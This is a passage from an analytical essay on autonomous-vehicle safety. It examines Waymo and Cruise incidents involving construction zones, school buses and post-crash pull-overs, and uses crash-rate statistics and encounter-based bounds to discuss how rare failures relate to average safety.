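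The planner with safety rules behaved similarly in the simulated work zones, though in the Bay Area the lanes were certainly closed.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. This last change is useful because the software no longer has to confirm the context before the car drives more carefully.

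The remedy did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. Overtaking a slow car is normal on a freeway, but it is dangerous when that car is a police vehicle keeping traffic away from something ahead.

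California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but has continued freeway tests with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo says that the recent incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

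The 16 entries into construction zones happened on only four days, with up to seven cars in one day. Cars with identical software may all make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers who misread a closure usually do so for different reasons. One missed closure can therefore bring several cars into a road crew's work area before anyone intervenes. Statistically, the 16 entries are closer to four independent failures than to 16. A few months without an incident are therefore weak evidence that a fix has worked, because the cars may not have met another closure of the kind they mishandle.

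### When a cautious response is harmful

Stopping and pulling over are standard fallbacks for a driverless car, but they can be dangerous or disruptive in the wrong setting.

If a single traffic signal loses power, a driverless car that stops there and waits may delay a few people. During the San Francisco power failure in December 2025, Waymo cars encountered unlit signals in many places. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that the cars froze and blocked other traffic. If each car needs remote help, a citywide failure can greatly increase the number of assistants required. Suppose 200 cars each need help once every ten minutes, and each request takes a minute to handle. The company then needs 20 assistants working without a break. On an ordinary day, with one request per car every five hours, the requests would take up less than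 one assistant's time. In a citywide failure, the cars therefore have to cross most unlit junctions without help or be taken off the road before they block it.

A driverless Cruise car caused serious harm by pulling over after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software classified the crash as a side impact and moved the car towards the edge of the road, as it would after many collisions, to avoid blocking traffic. The pedestrian was still under the car, which dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. The company never resumed its driverless taxi service, so the change was never properly tested in that service.

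### Towed trucks, gates and parked cars

The direction a vehicle points is usually a good clue to where it will go. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while another truck was towing it backwards and at an angle. Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed truck's motion. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles running software released before 20 December 2023. None of the later recalls discussed here involves a towed vehicle. This is only mildly encouraging, because tows at such an angle are rare.

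Waymo cars have also hit barriers that close off an otherwise usable road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. The recall applied to software older than the release of 7 November 2024. A driveway looks much the same with a thin chain across it, but a car that follows its normal route will hit the chain.

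The collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is a less clear example of the pattern. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. A student got out of the last of five queuing cars near her school and crossed quickly between that car and the one ahead. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Queues of cars are common, but one outside a school in the morning may hide children who are about to cross.

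According to the Waymo statement that Blad quotes, the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, this is good evidence that the car braked quickly. However, the model presumably assumes that the human driver approached at the same speed as the car, and a driver who had recognised the risk might already have been going more slowly.

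A small reduction would have been enough. If the car braked from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance, the highest speed from which it could have stopped in that distance is

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

With the same braking, a car travelling about 1 mph slower would have stopped just short of her. Slowing slightly in response to context can therefore matter as much as reacting very fast, although this calculation uses hindsight and does not show that 17 mph was unreasonable. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on 28 January. Blad reports that it will examine how the cars are meant to behave near schools, especially at the start and end of the school day.

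### Limits on weather, routes and hours

After the floods and the freeway incidents, Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from the places where they had failed. This reduced the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are permitted to drive. Reducing the domain is faster than introducing new software. Waymo imposed its flood restrictions on the day of the incident, whereas the freeway software took about a month after the events in May.

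A limit also requires less information, because a company can act on a flood warning for a whole district, while a car at the edge of a flooded road has to judge the depth of the water in front of it. Suppose that warnings are in force for 2% of operating hours and that 90% of encounters with flooded roads happen in those hours. Stopping all cars during warnings would prevent 90% of the encounters while reducing service by 2%. The other 10% would still happen, and the cars would handle them no better than before.

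The amount of service lost depends on how well the warnings match the hazard. In a northern city with 60 frosty nights a year, a company that stopped service on all of them would lose 16% of its nights, though clear ice might form on only a few. The company could narrow the limit with evidence discussed in the last section, such as rain before the frost or alerts from other cars, but it would then depend on the accuracy of that evidence.

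Companies may refuse to limit their operations when the hazard is part of everyday traffic. The Austin school district asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day but prevented most encounters with the district's buses. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said its cars were already safer than human drivers around school buses.

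### How often, and which part failed

Case reports collect failures, so judging how serious the school-bus problem was also requires the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus and waited correctly. NHTSA asked for this number, car by car, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Waymo has publicly given only a rough figure of thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. If that means 3,000 a week for 20 weeks, the 32 incidents counted in Austin and Atlanta would be a rate of about one in 1,900 encounters. But an encounter might include a bus that is moving or parked with its lights off. If only one encounter in ten involved a bus with its stop arm out, the rate would be one in 190. It would be higher if the districts' cameras missed some incidents or if incidents also happened in other cities.

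Peña has also pointed out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, a number the school district says it has since reduced. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met.

The reports also do little to identify which part of the system failed. The school-bus recall report is the most informative, since Waymo identifies the change in prediction and the feature that reacted to it. In the flood case, the car had detected the water, so perception worked at least in part, but the report does not include the software's estimate of the water's depth. For the freeway incidents, Waymo's phrase "and/or" leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zones or recognised them and entered anyway.

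Engineers with access to the recordings could often tell these explanations apart by replaying an incident in simulation and giving the planner a correct description of the closed lanes. If the car still drove into them, the fault would be in the planner; otherwise, it would be in perception. NHTSA's request covered some of the necessary material, including each car's planned paths and its predictions of how other road users would move.

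These cases might not support the theory that learned models miss context because of their training, since Waymo does not state in these reports whether the faulty parts were learned from data or written by engineers. The feature that keeps cars from blocking buses, for example, could be an ordinary written rule with a missing exception. Written rules can miss context too, so these cases are better evidence that context-dependent hazards are difficult for real systems than that machine learning is the reason.

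### A catalogue of hazards

The recalls cover only contexts in which cars have already failed. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) tries to identify others before cars fail in them. The paper, which appears in vehicle-safety conference proceedings published by NHTSA, describes a catalogue of more than 300 hazardous conditions, with examples from over a thousand recordings.

Czarnecki's method, called GOBI, starts with a structured list of things found on or near roads, such as trailers, traffic lights and manholes. It combines each with words for something going wrong, such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" or "exploding". Experts discard the combinations that make no sense and search public videos for examples of the rest. The videos also show hazards that nobody had thought of, which then go into the catalogue. For manholes alone, Czarnecki found bouncing covers, open shafts,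 fires, surges of water and a person climbing out.

Some of the hazards depend strongly on context. A dump truck with its bucket raised may be harmless on an open road but can hit an overpass. A festival next to a road makes it more likely that pedestrians are drunk, so a car needs to be more cautious near a person at the kerb. Czarnecki also lists cases in which automated cars drove over fallen power lines or a pressurised fire hose. A cable or hose on the ground may look like harmless debris unless the car takes account of the damaged pole or fire engine nearby.

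The method works less well for hazards that combine two ordinary things. With 200 things and 50 words for trouble, there are 10,000 combinations, which is feasible to check with a language model's help. With pairs of things, there are 19,900 pairs and, using the same 50 words, almost a million combinations. Repeated braking on ice is even harder to find this way, because braking is not a malfunction and no word for trouble would single it out. The search through videos is more likely to reveal it.

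People tend to share videos of unusual events, and Czarnecki deliberately uses this bias to find hazards. The catalogue therefore shows the range of hazards but not how common each one is. Czarnecki also does not test any driving system, so the catalogue cannot show which of the 300 conditions a current car would handle badly.

None of the recalls involve ice, perhaps partly because most of the cities named in these cases rarely freeze, although Kelety reports that Waymo now offers rides in Denver, which has cold winters. Mistakes on ice are also less likely to be reported. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing the stop arm, so the district could document violations even when nobody was hurt. No such camera records a car following too closely on an icy road, and if the car ahead never stops suddenly, the mistake doesn't lead to a crash or a citation.

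## What crash rates and mileage can show

Crash rates, which divide the number of crashes by the distance driven, are needed to tell whether driverless cars crash more often than people do. Recalls and incident reports are not enough. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that over that distance they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Press reports in May cited Waymo's earlier figure of more than 170 million miles. In an update at about that distance, Waymo gave nearly the same reductions (82% and 92%).

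| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately.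 The method has passed peer review, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, but the latest figures are the company's own update.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, using Waymo's published mileage but classifying the crashes themselves. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, which removed many trivial scrapes that only companies have to report. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The paper is still a preprint, and the judgement about reporting is subjective.

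The two analyses differ widely on how often people crash. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo gives 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and part is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars have a 76% lower injury crash rate than people in the first analysis and a 90% lower rate in the second, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Both baselines also include drunk and distracted drivers, so neither analysis compares the cars with only careful, sober drivers.

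### Rear-end crashes and empty cars

For the braking example, the most relevant crashes are those in which a car hits the one ahead. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars did this in only two crashes between two vehicles, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. If Waymo's cars avoided the car ahead by braking abruptly, we would expect drivers behind to hit them more often than usual. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

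Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all operators of automated cars. This preprint compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them from behind. Human drivers struck and were struck equally often. Together, these results are good evidence that driverless cars respond well to braking ahead on the roads where they usually drive, which are mostly dry.

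Injury figures may make driverless cars look safer than they are, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

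### Weather, light and road surface

Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues give separate crash rates for wet and dry roads. Teoh and colleagues do report that 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes (3.1%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in darkness, compared with 27% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that these percentages are not crash rates, because there are no figures for how many miles either group drove in each condition.

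The missing mileage could reverse the conclusion. If 5% of Waymo's 50 million miles were on wet roads, two crashes would mean 0.8 per million wet miles, compared with 1.3 on dry roads. If only 1% were wet, the rate would be 4 per million, about three times the dry rate. Even with the mileage, two crashes would be too few to support a firm conclusion.

Service limits make the wet mileage harder to estimate. Waymo suspended service in several cities during extreme weather in 2026, while people there could keep driving. Waymo's human baseline comes from the same places but not necessarily the same hours, because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

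These limits probably have little effect on the overall comparison. Even if Waymo's cars had never driven on a wet road, removing every wet-road crash from the human total would lower the human rate by only about 5%, and Waymo's rate would still be 67% lower. But the limits also remove the evidence about how the cars drive in bad weather. A fleet that stops for every flood will have no crashes in floods, however its cars would drive in one. Some of its passengers may travel with human drivers during those hours, and any crashes they have will not count against the fleet.

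Neither Waymo's data nor the human baseline includes driving in snow. Waymo limits the comparison to Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and notes that these cities have no appreciable snowfall. The comparison excludes its newer service in Denver.

In an older study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) tried to separate conditions. They compared 2,100 accidents involving automated cars and cars with driver assistance to about 35,000 involving human-driven cars. They report that automated cars' odds of an accident were 0.335 times the human figure in rain, 5.25 times at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times when turning.

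Every vehicle in the data had crashed, so these ratios compare the mix of crashes, not the risk per mile. A fleet might have one crash per million miles in daylight and three at dusk, while human drivers have five in both. If both groups drove the same share of their miles at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk would be 3, even though the fleet had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in both conditions.

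The dusk result also depends heavily on how Abdel-Aty and Ding matched the accidents. Before matching, 3.5% of the 2,100 accidents involving automated cars or cars with driver assistance happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of accidents involving human-driven cars. Even if all the dawn and dusk accidents in the first group had involved the 1,099 automated cars, the odds ratio would be only about 1.4. The data also include accidents in which a person was driving the automated car.

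Later work does not clearly confirm the result for turning. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human-driven ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large). Jang warns that the two studies were designed to answer different questions, so the new result does not refute the earlier one.

### Human drivers on slippery roads

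People also misjudge grip. *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives an average of 907,831 crashes a year on wet roads between 2005 and 2014, or 16% of all crashes. The 4.9% in the study by Teoh and colleagues is much lower, probably in large part because Waymo's cities are drier than the country overall.

FHWA's *Road Weather Management Program* attributes 24% of weather-related crashes and more than 1,300 deaths a year to snow, slush and ice. If that share applied to the weather-related crashes of 2005 to 2014, snow, slush and ice would account for about 300,000 crashes a year, or 5% of all crashes. These figures are old. An undated overview of the program attributes more than 1 million crashes and 3,000 deaths a year to all bad road weather, somewhat fewer than the 2005 to 2014 averages of 1.26 million crashes and 5,897 deaths.

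Drivers slow down in snow, but often not enough to keep their usual braking distance. FHWA reports that speeds on main city roads fall by 30 to 40% on snow or slush. With the friction coefficients used earlier, 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for snow, a driver would have to halve their speed to keep the same braking distance. At 35% below the usual speed, the braking distance is still 1.7 times as long. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the driver would have to slow by 65%. Drivers can partly compensate by leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

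The standard for a driverless car on ice is therefore human driving, not perfection. But crash counts do not show how safely people drive on ice, because they do not include the number of miles people drive on each surface. The driverless data also lack mileage by surface.

### Encounters instead of miles

A large total mileage may include very little experience of a rare context. If the context arises once every million miles, 170 million miles contain about 170 encounters. Let p be the chance that the car fails in one encounter. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect record:

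p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 170 encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.7% by the exact formula and 1.8% by the approximation. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

| The context arises once every | Encounters in 170 million miles | Highest compatible failure rate | Encounters in 271 million miles | Highest compatible failure rate |
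|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 1,700 | 0.18% | 2,713 | 0.11% |
| 1 million miles | 170 | 1.7% | 271 | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 17 | 16% | 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 million miles | 2 | 78% | 3 | 63% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But lowering them by driving alone takes a very long time. To show that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the context arises once every ten million miles, reaching that number takes 30 billion miles, or about 140 years at four million miles a week.

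The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and similar. Cars with the same software can violate the assumption of independence, as they did when several entered the same closed freeway lanes. If 271 encounters with flooded roads came from only 27 floods, and all the cars in each flood behaved alike, there would be 27 independent tests, and the limit would rise from 1.1% to 10.5%.

The second assumption fails if some encounters are much harder than others. A car may have driven on 271 icy roads, but if 268 had visible frost and three had clear ice, its record provides almost no evidence of how it handles clear ice. New software causes a similar problem because the old version's record may not predict how the new one will behave.

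The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure, but crash data can miss some. If a car followed too closely on every icy road, and this caused a crash one time in a hundred, there would still be a 6.6% chance of no crash in 271 encounters. By the usual 95% standard, a record with no crashes would therefore not rule out a car that makes the mistake every time. Companies can learn much more from the same miles by recording speeds and following distances on icy roads, and they can create more encounters on test tracks and in simulation.

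### Average safety and rare failures

A driving system can be much safer than people overall and still fail in particular contexts. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same period covered by the recalls for flooded roads and school buses. Even a context in which the system always fails can be hard to detect from its average crash rate. If a context arose once every ten million miles and always led to an injury crash, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 80%.

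Over 271 million miles, the failure would cause about 27 injury crashes, far fewer than the 841 that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided. If that estimate is roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until they could handle every rare context would have caused far more injuries than it prevented. This is a strong argument for judging driverless cars mainly by total harm, at least in the places and weather that the comparison covers.

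The argument is weaker when a shared flaw can affect many cars at once. For example, clear ice might form across a city while 500 driverless cars are in service, all driving as if the road were dry. If 5% of them had an injury crash, there would be 25 injury crashes in one morning. By comparison, Waymo would have about 140 in a year at four million miles a week and its current crash rate.

If such a morning came once in ten years, it would add only 2.5 crashes a year to the long-run average. But a few years of data would probably not include one, so the average from those years would not reflect the risk. The 25 crashes would also happen together, when ambulances were already busy and had to drive on the same slippery roads. A company therefore has good reason to test for shared flaws separately, even if its average record is excellent.

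Shared software also makes errors faster to correct, because one update can fix every car in the fleet, while human drivers each have to learn about ice for themselves. This only helps if the update works, and Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.
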